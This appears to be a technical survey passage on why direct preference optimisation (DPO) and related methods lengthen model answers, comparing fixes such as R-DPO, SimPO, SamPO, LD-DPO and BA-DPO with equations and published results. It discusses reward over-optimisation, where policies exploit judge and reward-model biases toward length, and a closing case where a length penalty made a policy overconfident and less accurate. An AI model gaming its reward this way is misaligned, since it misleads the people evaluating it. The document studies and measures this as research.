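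The KL penalty carries over to DPO only in part. PPO compares the policy with the reference model on answers the policy has just generated, so it penalises drift in whatever the policy currently produces. DPO compares the two models only on the answers in the preference pairs. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the KL constraint as implicit, because it enters only through the reference model's probabilities in the loss.

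### Answers that appear in no pair

This gap matters for length. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and the data contain only one pair, the two shorter answers. The first row below shows the reference model's probabilities, and the second shows the policy's probabilities after training.

| | 100 tokens, in the pair | 200 tokens, in the pair | 400 tokens, in no pair | Mean length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
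| Before | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 200 tokens |
| After | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 300 tokens |

The average answer is 50% longer, but the DPO loss is still 0.69, whichever answer people preferred. Both answers in the pair have become half as likely, so their implicit rewards have fallen by the same amount and the difference between those rewards is still zero.

The change would affect the RLHF objective. The KL divergence from the reference model has risen from 0 to 0.38, which would lower the objective by 0.038 points at $\beta = 0.1$. A length penalty of 0.001 per token would lower it by another 0.1. The reward model would also score the 400-token answer, though possibly too high.

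The same thing can happen when the shorter answer in the pair is the preferred one. Suppose training makes the 100-token answer three times as likely as the 200-token one, and the policy can also produce a 400-token answer. The mean length is 180 tokens if the probabilities of the three answers, from shortest to longest, are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, but 290 tokens if they are 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6. The loss is the same in both cases because it depends only on the ratio between the first two probabilities.

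*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives a more extreme example. The reference model assigns the third answer zero probability, and the only preference pair ranks the first answer above the second. The DPO loss reaches its minimum whenever the second answer has zero probability, so a policy that produces the first answer 10% of the time and the third 90% of the time minimises it. The RLHF optimum can't include the third answer, because it multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer, and here that probability is zero. The paper proves more generally that every policy RLHF could reach with a reward model fitted to the data also minimises the DPO loss, but that RLHF can't reach some of the policies that minimise it.

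Real language models give almost every answer some probability, so the RLHF optimum can also give some to unseen answers. Xu and colleagues tested how much this matters with small networks, eight prompts and eight possible answers. DPO raised one unseen answer's probability from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also scored some unseen answers too high, but PPO kept their probabilities low because its KL penalty applied to them.

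In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the same shift in a model that generates short sequences one step at a time. They fine-tuned it on the preferred sequence from a single pair, then trained it with DPO and two related losses, IPO and SLiC. With all three, both sequences in the pair became less likely and some unseen sequences became much more likely.

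DPO usually starts from a model already fine-tuned on the preferred answers, so almost any change to the policy makes those answers less likely on average. This is not a fault in itself. In experiments on Reddit summaries, win rates first rose as the probabilities of the preferred answers fell, and dropped only after those probabilities had fallen further. But the probability taken from these answers has to go to others, and the DPO loss does not limit how long those are.

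The loss doesn't favour the 400-token answer either, so which unseen answers become more likely depends on how the network generalises from the training pairs. The only way to find out whether longer answers do is to train models and measure the length of their answers.

### How much longer do answers become?

Park and colleagues used DPO to train Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on Anthropic's dialogues and the Reddit summaries. The preferred answers in the data were only slightly longer than the rejected ones, at 79.6 tokens against 75.7 for the dialogues and 37.9 against 35.2 for the summaries. After DPO, the model's answers were about twice as long as those in the data. Smaller values of $\beta$ led to longer answers.

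With $\beta = 0.1$ on the dialogues, answers became almost twice as long as the fine-tuned model's within the first tenth of an epoch. The win rate peaked at about the same point, while length and KL divergence kept rising. Park and colleagues suspect that much of the early gain in win rate came from the length bias of GPT-4, the judge.

More recent starting models don't always behave this way. Lu and colleagues trained two models with DPO on UltraFeedback and measured the length of their AlpacaEval answers. The average answer from Tulu 2 13B, which had previously received only supervised fine-tuning, grew from 262 tokens to 372. The average for Llama 3 8B Instruct hardly changed, from 421 to 422, which Lu and colleagues attribute to its earlier training with RLHF and DPO. A model that already writes long answers may have less to gain from longer ones.

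### Does the implicit reward favour length?

Park and colleagues found that the implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on the preference pairs. On answers generated by the trained policies, however, length explained 30% to 46% of the reward's variance, which corresponds to correlations of 0.55 to 0.68. They conclude that answers grow longer under DPO for much the same reason as under RLHF, which is that the reward is inaccurate on answers unlike those in the training data.

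The first result means that a developer who checks the implicit reward for length bias on the preference data may find none, even if the policy's answers have doubled in length. Rafailov and colleagues also found in their follow-up that the implicit reward's accuracy on preference pairs barely predicted the policy's win rate, so the usual test for a reward model is unreliable here too.

The second result is weaker evidence than it looks. The log of an answer's probability is a sum over its tokens, so the implicit reward is also a sum:

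$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta \sum_{t=1}^{L} \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

When the policy generates the answer, the expected value of each term is a KL divergence, which is never negative. Longer answers therefore tend to accumulate more implicit reward, even if training has changed only the policy's word choice and has not made it favour length. For example, if the terms average 0.02 and $\beta$ is 0.1, a 100-token answer has an expected implicit reward of 0.2 and a 200-token answer 0.4. Some of the 30–46% must come from this effect. The growth in answer length is better evidence because it doesn't depend on how the reward is calculated.

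The same caution applies to a pattern that Rafailov and colleagues found across Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. Length explained more of the implicit reward's variance in the smallest model than in the larger ones, and more when training kept the policy closer to the reference model. They hypothesise that a model with little capacity, or little room to change, relies more on simple features such as length.

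If that is right, raising $\beta$ is a crude way to control length. It shortens answers, but length may then account for a larger share of what the policy has learned. Park and colleagues also found only a weak link between KL divergence and length. Some of their runs with the length term in the loss matched the average length of ordinary runs at $\beta = 0.5$, but had moved significantly further from the reference model and had higher win rates. A policy can therefore change a good deal without writing longer answers, and a high $\beta$ also limits those changes.

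### Is the loss itself biased?

Lu and colleagues offer another explanation, based on the same sum over tokens. With $\beta = 0.1$, an answer gains one point of implicit reward when its log-ratio rises by 10. This requires each token to become about 10.5% more likely in a 100-token answer, but only 5.1% more likely in a 200-token answer. They argue that DPO therefore overestimates the reward when the preferred answer is the longer one and underestimates it when it is the shorter one, so longer preferred answers have more influence on training.

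The sum alone doesn't establish this. If the rejected answer is longer, small reductions in the probability of each of its tokens widen the margin just as quickly. A wide margin also reduces a pair's weight in later updates, as the gradient formula shows.

*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2024) gives a reason why the two cases might still differ. DPO makes the longer answer more likely when it wins and less likely when it loses, but, as in the three-answer problem, the probability removed from it need not go to the shorter answer. Training on a balanced set of pairs would therefore favour longer answers on average.

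Their mathematical argument is less convincing. They differentiate the loss with respect to the two answers' probabilities and find that the less probable answer, usually the longer one, has the larger derivative. But training changes the network's weights, and in the gradient with respect to those weights, the two log-probabilities have equal and opposite coefficients, so the imbalance they describe cancels out. A longer answer's log-probability still has more terms, which is Lu and colleagues' point.

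The two explanations are compatible, since a loss that responds strongly to long answers could also lead the policy to generalise towards length. However, developers need new pairs from the current policy if the problem is missing answers, and a different loss if it is the sum over tokens.

### Balancing the pairs

Balancing the preference data works the same way with DPO as with a reward model, because it happens before training. It takes almost no computation, but making the longer response win as often as the shorter one means discarding at least 11% of WebGPT's pairs, 19% of Stack's and 26% of RLCD's. Balancing within narrow bands of length difference, as Singhal and colleagues did, may remove more.

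A more drastic selection can ruin the policy. Lu and colleagues used DPO to train Tulu 2 13B on each of two sets of 27,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. The preferred answer was always longer in one set and always shorter in the other. The table gives the results on IFEval, which tests instruction following, and the average over five benchmarks, including IFEval.

| Training pairs | IFEval | Average of five benchmarks |
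|---|---|---|
| None (fine-tuned model) | 37.2% | 49.7% |
| Preferred answer always longer | 37.9% | 51.0% |
| Preferred answer always shorter | 6.0% | 40.6% |
| All of UltraFeedback | 43.8% | 52.0% |

Training only on pairs in which the shorter answer won was much worse than not training. In such data, length predicts every label, so the policy can fit the pairs by learning little more than to be brief. Balanced data avoid this, but they still provide no direct training signal about answers longer than those in the pairs. In the three-answer example, selecting among the existing pairs could not directly lower the probability of the 400-token answer.

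### Relabelling the pairs

A corrected reward model can also label the preferred answer in each pair. DPO then trains on the new labels without using the reward model again. Zhao and colleagues used their length-corrected reward model this way and got shorter answers and higher win rates.

Most of the work in relabelling is training or obtaining a reward model and then correcting it. Scoring takes less work, because each answer needs only one score. But the new labels inherit the reward model's mistakes, and they record only which answer won. A pair with corrected scores of 1.0 and 0.9 gets the same label as a pair with scores of 1.0 and −3.0, so DPO treats a narrow win and a clear one the same. Relabelling an existing dataset also leaves the answers unchanged, so the policy can still drift towards answers that no pair contains.

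### Iterative DPO with a penalised reward

Iterative DPO deals with the missing answers by collecting new pairs from the policy as it changes. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Workflow*, give a detailed recipe, which they applied to a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B model:

1. The current policy writes 16 answers to each of 20,000 prompts.
2. A reward model scores them, and the best and worst answers to each prompt become a preference pair.
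3. DPO trains the policy on all the pairs collected so far, with the original fine-tuned model as the reference.
4. The new policy starts the next round. There are three rounds, each with new prompts.

This brings back a score from which a developer can subtract. Dong and colleagues used

$$\tilde r(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\,|y|,$$

where $|y|$ is the number of characters and $\lambda$ is 0.001. The penalty affects only the choice of the best and worst answers. Suppose three answers have 500, 1,000 and 2,000 characters and scores of 0.5, 2.0 and 2.6. Without the penalty, the longest is the best. With it, the scores become 0.0, 1.0 and 0.6, so the middle answer becomes the preferred one. DPO's loss stays exactly as it was.

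Sampling also fixes the problem in the three-answer example. Once the policy produces the 400-token answer 60% of the time, 16 samples will almost certainly include it. The reward model then scores it, and the length penalty lowers its score more than those of the other two answers. If it ranks last after the penalty, DPO makes it less likely.

Dong and colleagues needed the penalty even though their reward model had only a slight length bias. The correlation between score and length among answers to the same prompt averaged 0.06, compared with 0.19 for UltraRM-13B, an older reward model. Yet the policy's answers became much longer than the fine-tuned model's. Always taking the best and worst of 16 answers may magnify a small bias, and each round builds on the last.

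The next table compares the resulting models. Length is the average on Arena-Hard, relative to iterative DPO without a penalty.

| Training | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | Relative length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO on fixed pairs | 22.5% | 22.4 | not reported |
| Iterative DPO | 31.3% | 29.1 | 100% |
| Iterative DPO with length penalty | 38.1% | 22.1 | 58% |
| Iterative DPO with UltraRM-13B | 20.7% | 24.3 | 114% |

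The penalty cut the average length by 42% and raised the length-controlled win rate by nearly seven points. But it erased all of that iteration's gain on Arena-Hard, which did not correct for length. Dong and colleagues suggest that Arena-Hard's judge favours long answers, and the last row supports this. The UltraRM model's answers were twice as long as the penalised model's, and it scored higher on Arena-Hard but 17 points lower on AlpacaEval. Arena-Hard's prompts may also need more detail, however, in which case the penalty removed useful detail. Other tests were inconclusive, with the penalised model doing better on two sets of programming problems and worse on school mathematics and TruthfulQA.

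Iteration doesn't reliably control length without the penalty. Lu and colleagues tested a different version of iterative DPO, which updates the reference model between rounds. Compared with ordinary DPO, Tulu 2's answers grew from 372 to 400 tokens, though Llama 3's shrank from 422 to 403.

Dong and colleagues' method requires a reward model and 320,000 sampled and scored answers in each round, or 960,000 in total. It is still simpler than PPO, which must keep the policy, value network, reward model and reference model in memory together. The strength of the length penalty also needs tuning, and like the fixed penalty in PPO, it penalises useful detail as much as padding.

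## What do length controls built for DPO and its relatives achieve?

Length controls built for DPO usually shorten answers, often without lowering their scores from language-model judges. Length-regularised DPO (R-DPO) adds a length term to the loss, on the assumption that preference data favour long answers. SimPO, SamPO and LD-DPO change how the loss adds up the log-probabilities of an answer's tokens, on the assumption that the sum itself favours length. R-DPO has shortened answers in most comparisons, but the strength of its length term is hard to set. None of the four methods directly controls the length of answers outside the preference pairs. Results for the same method also differ a good deal between papers.

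### Putting the length penalty into the loss

Park and colleagues derived R-DPO by subtracting $\alpha$ per token in the RLHF objective and then repeating the steps that lead to DPO:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y) - \alpha\,|y|\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big]$$

The optimal policy $\pi^*$ is the same as for the ordinary length penalty. Solving for the reward gives

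$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big] + \alpha\,|y| + \beta\log Z(x).$$

The length term is now positive. Here $r$ is the reward behind people's choices, length bias included, while the policy is optimal for $r - \alpha|y|$. Recovering $r$ from the policy therefore means adding the penalty back. In the Bradley-Terry model $Z(x)$ cancels as before, which leaves

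$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{R-DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l) + \alpha\big(|y_w| - |y_l|\big)\Big)\Big],$$

where $\hat r$ is the implicit reward. When people chose the longer answer, the new term already explains part of their choice. The implicit reward has less to explain, so the policy moves less towards that answer.

The gradient has the same form as DPO's, but the weight on each pair becomes

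$$\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_l) - \hat r(x,y_w) - \alpha(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big).$$

At the start of training both implicit rewards are zero, so DPO gives every pair a weight of 0.5. With $\alpha = 0.01$, R-DPO gives a pair a weight of 0.27 if the preferred answer is 100 tokens longer and 0.73 if it is 100 tokens shorter. Park and colleagues describe this as a separate learning rate for each pair. The length term also changes the solution that training converges to, because the implicit reward only has to fit the part of the preferences that length doesn't explain.

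### When does R-DPO match the ordinary penalty?

The earlier example had a 100-token answer with a reward of 1.0 and a 200-token answer with a reward of 1.5, which the reference model wrote equally often. With that gap of half a point, people prefer the long answer 62% of the time. If they judge the pair often enough for the data to reflect this rate, the R-DPO loss is lowest when the implicit reward gap plus $100\alpha$ equals 0.5. With $\beta = 0.5$, this gives:

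| $\alpha$ | Length term | Implicit reward gap | Probability of the long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 73% |
| 0.005 | 0.5 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.01 | 1.0 | −0.5 | 27% |

These are the same probabilities as with the ordinary penalty.

The match can fail when data are scarce, and many datasets contain only one preference label per pair. If that label favours the long answer, the R-DPO loss keeps falling as the implicit reward gap grows, whatever the value of $\alpha$, so it has no minimum. The loss for a reward model fitted to a single label has no minimum either, but the reward model's training ends before the policy's begins, so the penalty is subtracted from a fixed score. With R-DPO, only the end of training, or what the network has learned from other pairs, stops the implicit reward gap from growing until it outweighs the penalty.

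R-DPO's length term also doesn't match the ordinary penalty for answers that appear in no pair, such as the 400-token answer in the previous section. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the penalty would take four points off that answer's reward, but R-DPO's term never applies to it.

Park and colleagues' measurements are consistent with this weakness. With a strong length term, the implicit reward correlated negatively with length on the preference pairs. On the policy's own answers, it still rose strongly with length, although some of that rise comes from summing over tokens (see the previous section).

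### Results on Pythia 2.8B

On both the Anthropic dialogues and the Reddit summaries, R-DPO's answers were much shorter than DPO's and only slightly longer than the fine-tuned model's. GPT-4 judged the answers against the preferred ones in the data. At the same $\beta$, the length term raised the win rate slightly on the dialogues and lowered it slightly on the summaries, but neither change was statistically significant. Keeping a similar win rate with much shorter answers is a good result, because GPT-4 tends to favour long ones.

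Park and colleagues report larger gains when they compare low-$\beta$ R-DPO runs with ordinary DPO runs at $\beta = 0.5$ that gave answers of the same length. R-DPO's win rates were nearly 20 points higher on the dialogues and nearly 15 points higher on the summaries. These margins show that a length term is a better way to shorten answers than a high $\beta$. They don't measure R-DPO's gain over the best DPO run, because the high $\beta$ had held back the DPO runs used here.

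Park and colleagues also compared R-DPO with the DPO run on the dialogues, in which the win rate had peaked early. R-DPO improved throughout two epochs. It ended with a higher win rate than DPO, answers little more than half as long, and less than 40% of the KL divergence. Park and colleagues hypothesise that DPO quickly learns to write longer answers and then fails to learn subtler features of the data.

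This run used $\alpha = 0.1$, ten times the highest value in the main dialogue experiments. At that strength, a pair whose preferred answer is 50 tokens longer starts with a weight below 1%, so the policy learned almost entirely from pairs in which the shorter answer was preferred or the lengths were close. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one setting on one dataset.

### Does length control prevent over-optimisation?

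If DPO's early peak came only from length, removing the length bias should let the policy keep improving. Over-optimisation has a longer history in RLHF. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it by treating one reward model as the truth. The true score first rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. Rafailov and colleagues applied their formula for reinforcement learning to DPO and two related losses, IPO and SLiC, in the 2024 follow-up to the DPO paper:

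$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}[\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}]}$$

Here $R$ is the true score, for which they substituted GPT-4's win rates, and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. The curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$ and falls beyond it.

They trained Pythia models of three sizes on the Reddit summaries with seven values of $\beta$. All three losses produced the expected hump. Runs allowed to move far from the reference model peaked after about a quarter of an epoch and then got worse. The largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, over-optimised less, and hardly at all with IPO.

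Adding R-DPO's length term to the 2.8-billion-parameter model did not remove the hump and may have made it worse. The regularised policy had higher length-corrected win rates than ordinary DPO, but lower win rates when both stayed close to the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues conclude that length is only one of the features a policy can exploit.

This is hard to reconcile with Park and colleagues' steadily improving run if length explains most of DPO's early peak. But the two experiments used different datasets, and the judge's bias towards long answers may have lowered the regularised policy's scores. The follow-up covers many more settings, so it is the better guide to over-optimisation in general.

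### SimPO averages over tokens

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, replaced DPO's implicit reward with the average log-probability of an answer's tokens, multiplied by $\beta$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)\right]$$

SimPO needs no reference model, which saves about 10% of the memory and 20% of the running time compared with DPO. The margin $\gamma$ sets how far the preferred answer must lead the rejected one. With $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 1.6$, the settings used for one model, the preferred answer reaches the margin only when its tokens are on average 2.2 times as probable as the rejected answer's.

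SimPO attributes length growth to summing log-probabilities over tokens. If a model gives each token a probability of one half, a 100-token answer has a log-probability of −69 and a 200-token answer −139. A reward based on these sums puts the longer answer about 70 behind before multiplying by $\beta$, so training has to inflate its probability whenever people preferred it. SimPO uses the average instead, which is −0.69 for both answers. Meng and colleagues also wanted the reward to resemble the quantity that guides generation, which is roughly average log-probability. For almost half of the training pairs that DPO's implicit reward ranked correctly, the average log-probability favoured the rejected answer.

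They tested each part of the loss by removing it. The table gives the length-controlled and raw win rates on AlpacaEval.

| Loss | Mistral 7B, base | Mistral 7B, instruct |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 15.1%, 12.5% | 26.8%, 24.9% |
| SimPO | 21.5%, 20.8% | 32.1%, 34.8% |
| SimPO without the margin | 16.8%, 14.3% | 30.9%, 34.2% |
| SimPO without length normalisation | 11.9%, 13.2% | 19.1%, 19.7% |

Without normalisation, the policies wrote long, repetitive answers and did much worse. Normalisation shortened answers in most cases, by up to 25%. But this test does not show that DPO needs normalising, because the 70-point handicap exists only in a loss without a reference model. DPO compares the policy with a reference model, so both answers start with an implicit reward of zero, however long they are.

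Meng and colleagues acknowledge that DPO's reference model partly counteracts the effect of length. The rank correlation between an answer's average log-probability and its length was 0.82 for SimPO without length normalisation, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for SimPO. Yet DPO's answers were about as long as SimPO's, and sometimes slightly shorter, so brevity does not explain SimPO's advantage over DPO in these experiments.

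Meng and colleagues also released models trained this way. The strongest, built on Gemma 2 9B, raised the length-controlled win rate from 51.1% to 72.4%, while its answers grew from 1,571 to 1,833 characters. On Chatbot Arena it moved from 36th place to 25th in September 2024, the highest position of any model below 10 billion parameters. Users therefore preferred it, though the added length may explain some of that preference. A stronger reward model had also chosen its training pairs, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the loss.

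Lamparth and colleagues note that the paper on LMPO, a related method, reports failing to reproduce SimPO's results. When Lu and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B with SimPO on the Anthropic dialogues, its answers averaged 15 tokens. It once replied only "Sure!" where the preferred answer offered to send links. GPT-4 still preferred SimPO's answers to the fine-tuned model's 79% of the time, so a high win rate did not guarantee useful answers. On the Reddit summaries, SimPO's win rate was 33%.

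Recent papers still present SimPO as a remedy for DPO's length problem. They include *SteadyThought* (2026), on reasoning models, and *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a theoretical overview. The overview attributes length growth to annotators who prefer longer answers. SimPO's per-token averaging does not remove that cause, because a policy can still learn to write longer answers from biased labels.

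### SamPO compares equal numbers of tokens

Lu and colleagues accept that biased data make answers longer, but argue that DPO's sum over tokens does too. Their method, SamPO, keeps the reference model and counts the same number of tokens from each answer. If the answers have 200 and 100 tokens, it draws 100 tokens at random from the longer one and uses all of the shorter one. As *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) explains, both networks still process the complete answers, and the sampling affects only which log-ratios enter the sum.

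Suppose every token in both answers becomes about 5% more likely, a log-ratio of 0.05. With $\beta = 0.1$, DPO's implicit reward is 1.0 for the long answer and 0.5 for the short one, although their tokens have changed equally. SamPO gives both 0.5. On average, SamPO's margin is the difference between the two answers' mean log-ratios, multiplied by $\beta$ and the shorter answer's length.

The best evidence for Lu and colleagues' explanation comes from the subset of UltraFeedback in which the preferred answer was always shorter. Tulu 2 13B's average over five benchmarks stayed at 49.7% with SamPO but fell to 40.6% with DPO, and its IFEval score was 33.9% with SamPO and 6.0% with DPO. Both methods used the same labels, so the loss must have caused much of the damage. But SamPO only matched the model's average before preference training, so it prevented harm without a clear benefit from the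 pairs.

Lu and colleagues also tried averaging the log-ratios and multiplying by the mean length of the two answers. On the full data, this gave shorter answers than SamPO (283 tokens against 339) but a lower length-controlled win rate (14.5% against 17.6%). They think that averaging discards useful variation between tokens.

In a human evaluation, 30 annotators marked answers from a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model as acceptable or not. The average share of acceptable answers was 70.0% before preference training, 72.0% after DPO and 78.2% after SamPO. Human evaluation is rare in this research, most of which is also done at a smaller scale. But Lu and colleagues do not report how long the answers were. Lamparth and colleagues similarly object that SamPO's validation as a whole doesn't separate gains in quality from reductions in length.

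*Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2025) tested SamPO independently on Mistral 7B. Adding SamPO to DPO shortened answers from 1,569 to 1,319 characters, and raised the length-controlled win rate from 12.9% to 22.4% and the raw win rate from 10.6% to 15.6%. Adding it to SimPO changed almost nothing, as expected, since SimPO's loss already averages over tokens.

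SamPO does not always produce sensible lengths. On the Reddit summaries, Lu and colleagues' SamPO policy averaged 70 tokens, against 54 for DPO. In one test in *Style-Debiased DPO*, which uses preference training to teach a model new facts, SamPO's answers shrank to two words. Its final score there was still higher than ordinary DPO's (57.3 against 54.6), so very short answers may have suited the task.

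### LD-DPO discounts the excess

Liu and colleagues, whose argument that DPO is sensitive to length appeared in the previous section, also blame the loss. Their method, LD-DPO, counts every token up to the length of the shorter answer in full and gives less weight to the rest. With $m = \min(|y_w|, |y_l|)$, the log-probability it uses is

$$\log\tilde\pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{t \le m}\log\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \;+\; \lambda\sum_{t > m}\log\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

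Setting $\lambda$ to 1 gives ordinary DPO, and setting it to 0 excludes every token past the end of the shorter answer. At 0.5, if one answer has 200 tokens and the other has 100, the last 100 tokens of the longer answer get half weight.

The LD-DPO experiments used base and chat versions of Llama 2 13B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B, trained on UltraFeedback. On AlpacaEval, LD-DPO's answers were 8% to 39% shorter than DPO's, and its length-controlled win rate was 2 to 5 points higher for all six models. The paper reports no raw win rates alongside these figures.

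For Llama 3 8B Instruct, answers became much shorter as $\lambda$ fell from 1 to 0.5, but changed little below that. Scores were highest at 0.5 and lower when the extra tokens were ignored completely, which suggests that those tokens contain some of what people preferred. The best values for the three chat models ranged from 0.3 for Llama 2 to 0.6 for Qwen2, from which Liu and colleagues infer that more capable models are less sensitive to length. Their inference resembles Rafailov and colleagues' finding that small models rely more on length, but it is based on few models, and with a single benchmark score, a nearby $\lambda$ could easily have come out best.

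Liu and colleagues attribute length growth mainly to pairs whose preferred answer is longer, but another of their tests complicates this explanation. Discounting only the excess length in rejected answers cut Llama 3's average answer from 393 tokens to 351, about as much as discounting only the excess in preferred answers, which cut it to 352. Doing both cut it to 308. Discounting the excess in rejected answers might be expected to lengthen the model's answers, since it weakens the push against long rejected ones, but Liu and colleagues suggest that it redirects training towards the shorter preferred answer.

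### Comparing the methods

The next table shows both teams' length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval and their average answer lengths in tokens. The teams used different judges, so win rates are comparable only within a column.

| Method | Tulu 2 13B (Lu and colleagues) | Llama 3 8B Instruct (Lu and colleagues) | Llama 3 8B, base (Liu and colleagues) | Llama 3 8B Instruct (Liu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
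| Before preference training | 10.0%, 262 | 22.9%, 421 | 8.4%, 167 | 38.3%, 326 |
| DPO | 15.0%, 372 | 23.2%, 422 | 12.6%, 235 | 40.2%, 393 |
| R-DPO | 13.4%, 250 | 27.4%, 377 | 12.2%, 155 | 41.1%, 318 |
| SimPO | 7.8%, 336 | 31.3%, 375 | 10.0%, 194 | 39.1%, 374 |
| SamPO | 17.6%, 339 | 32.0%, 375 | 14.6%, 200 | 40.8%, 368 |
| LD-DPO | not tested | not tested | 16.8%, 144 | 44.0%, 308 |

Liu and colleagues' own method, LD-DPO, has the highest win rate in every column. Tuning may explain part of this, since they tried ten values of $\lambda$ for LD-DPO but report a single setting each for R-DPO and SimPO.

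The two teams also got different results from DPO itself. Lu and colleagues found that it left Llama 3 8B Instruct's answers at the same length, which they put down to the model's earlier training. Liu and colleagues started from the same model and dataset, but found that the answers grew by 21%. Training settings or the way each team sampled answers must therefore matter as well as the model's earlier training.

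R-DPO usually shortened answers more than SimPO or SamPO did, but its win rate was often close to DPO's. Meng and colleagues found the same in four settings, where R-DPO's length-controlled win rate ranged from 0.6 points below DPO's to 2.3 points above it. But R-DPO doesn't always shorten answers much. Park and colleagues saw large reductions on the Anthropic dialogues, while Lu and colleagues' R-DPO policy averaged 246 tokens on the same dialogues, compared with 250 for their DPO policy.

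Researchers have used very different values of $\alpha$, which may partly explain the mixed results. Meng and colleagues searched between 0.05 and 1, and Liu and colleagues used 0.05. *Weights-Rotated Preference Optimization for Large Language Models* (2025) used 0.003, tuned on a validation set. When the preferred answer is 100 tokens longer, an $\alpha$ of 0.003 lowers the pair's starting weight from 50% to 43%. An $\alpha$ of 0.05 lowers it to 0.7%, so the policy learns almost nothing from that pair. Some of these comparisons may have tested R-DPO with an $\alpha$ so high that it effectively discarded much of the data.

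### A 2026 test with individual annotators

*BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) reports a newer comparison on MultiPref, a dataset that records which of 227 annotators made each judgement. It counts an answer as long if it has at least 1.5 times as many words as the other. In pairs with a long answer, annotators chose the long answer 73% of the time.

Their own method adds a term to DPO's loss, much as R-DPO does, but learns the term's size during training. The term is $\theta$ when the preferred answer is the long one, $-\theta$ when the rejected answer is, and zero when neither is. A more detailed version learns a separate $\theta$ for each annotator and gets similar results.

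The test for any remaining length bias compared how accurately the implicit reward predicted held-out judgements on pairs with and without a long answer. A policy that has learned the annotators' length bias should be more accurate on pairs that include a long answer. The table gives average answer length and this accuracy gap in percentage points, averaged over three runs.

| Method | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Llama 3.1 8B |
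|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 289 tokens | 310 tokens |
| DPO | 385 tokens, +12.6 | 378 tokens, +9.5 |
| R-DPO, $\alpha = 0.005$ | 311 tokens, −4.0 | 317 tokens, −3.8 |
| SamPO | 421 tokens, +8.8 | 383 tokens, +6.1 |
| BA-DPO, one shared $\theta$ | 341 tokens, +1.9 | 344 tokens, +3.4 |

R-DPO removed 77% and 89% of the length that DPO had added, while BA-DPO removed about half. A fourfold change in $\alpha$, to 0.02, turned R-DPO's moderate correction into a damaging one, cutting its answers to 138 tokens, less than half the fine-tuned model's length.

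R-DPO's negative gap doesn't by itself establish that the policy had come to prefer shorter answers, which is how Ferrara and colleagues read it. If the implicit reward is right on 60% of the pairs without a long answer, a gap of −4 points means it is right on 56% of the pairs with one. It could reach 56% while still scoring the long answer higher in most of those pairs, because the annotators chose the long answer 73% of the time. A gap of zero isn't necessarily the right target either, since some of the longer answers were presumably better.

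The comparison doesn't show which method produced the best answers. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the reward model used as the judge ranked the policies in order of length, with the fine-tuned model lowest and SamPO highest.

On these data, SamPO equalised the number of tokens but did not shorten answers at all. This is evidence against the sum over tokens being the main cause of length growth here. Where annotators favour long answers this consistently, the labels may matter more than the sum. SamPO also moved the model further from the reference model than DPO did, possibly because sampling shrinks the margin on pairs with a long preferred answer, so those pairs keep a high weight for longer. On UltraFeedback, SamPO mostly did shorten answers, so which cause matters more probably depends on the dataset.

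BA-DPO avoids choosing $\alpha$ by hand, but like the corrected reward models, it cannot determine from the labels how much of the preference for length is a bias. Ferrara and colleagues show that moving an amount $c$ from every annotator's bias $\theta$ to the reward of long answers fits the labels equally well, but multiplies the policy's odds of writing the long version of an answer by $e^{c/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.1$, moving 0.1 points makes those odds 2.7 times as high.

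In their runs, $\theta$ settled at about 0.8 for the smaller model and 0.7 for the larger one. Training reached the same value from two starting points. If every win by a long answer were counted as bias, $\theta$ would be 0.99. Ferrara and colleagues' default keeps the policy's tendency to write long answers near the reference model's, so any excess from before preference training remains.

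## Does removing length bias improve answers, or does it move the fault elsewhere?

Removing length bias can do either, and a developer who measures only length and win rate may not notice the difference. In a 2026 experiment by Lamparth and colleagues, a length penalty shortened answers, but the policy was also wrong more often on open-ended questions and stated more confidence in its answers. They call this kind of failure reward bias substitution. The experiment used only one small policy and one reward model, so it doesn't establish how common the failure is. Several other methods have produced shorter answers that judges preferred, though few of those experiments checked for side effects.

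### Why a length penalty changes more than length

Many features of an answer vary with its length. Fein and colleagues tested reward models on pairs such as "The answer is 12" and "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is 12". The second is seven words longer. The stronger of Lamparth and colleagues' two length penalties subtracts 0.08 points per token, so a policy that drops those words gains more than half a point.

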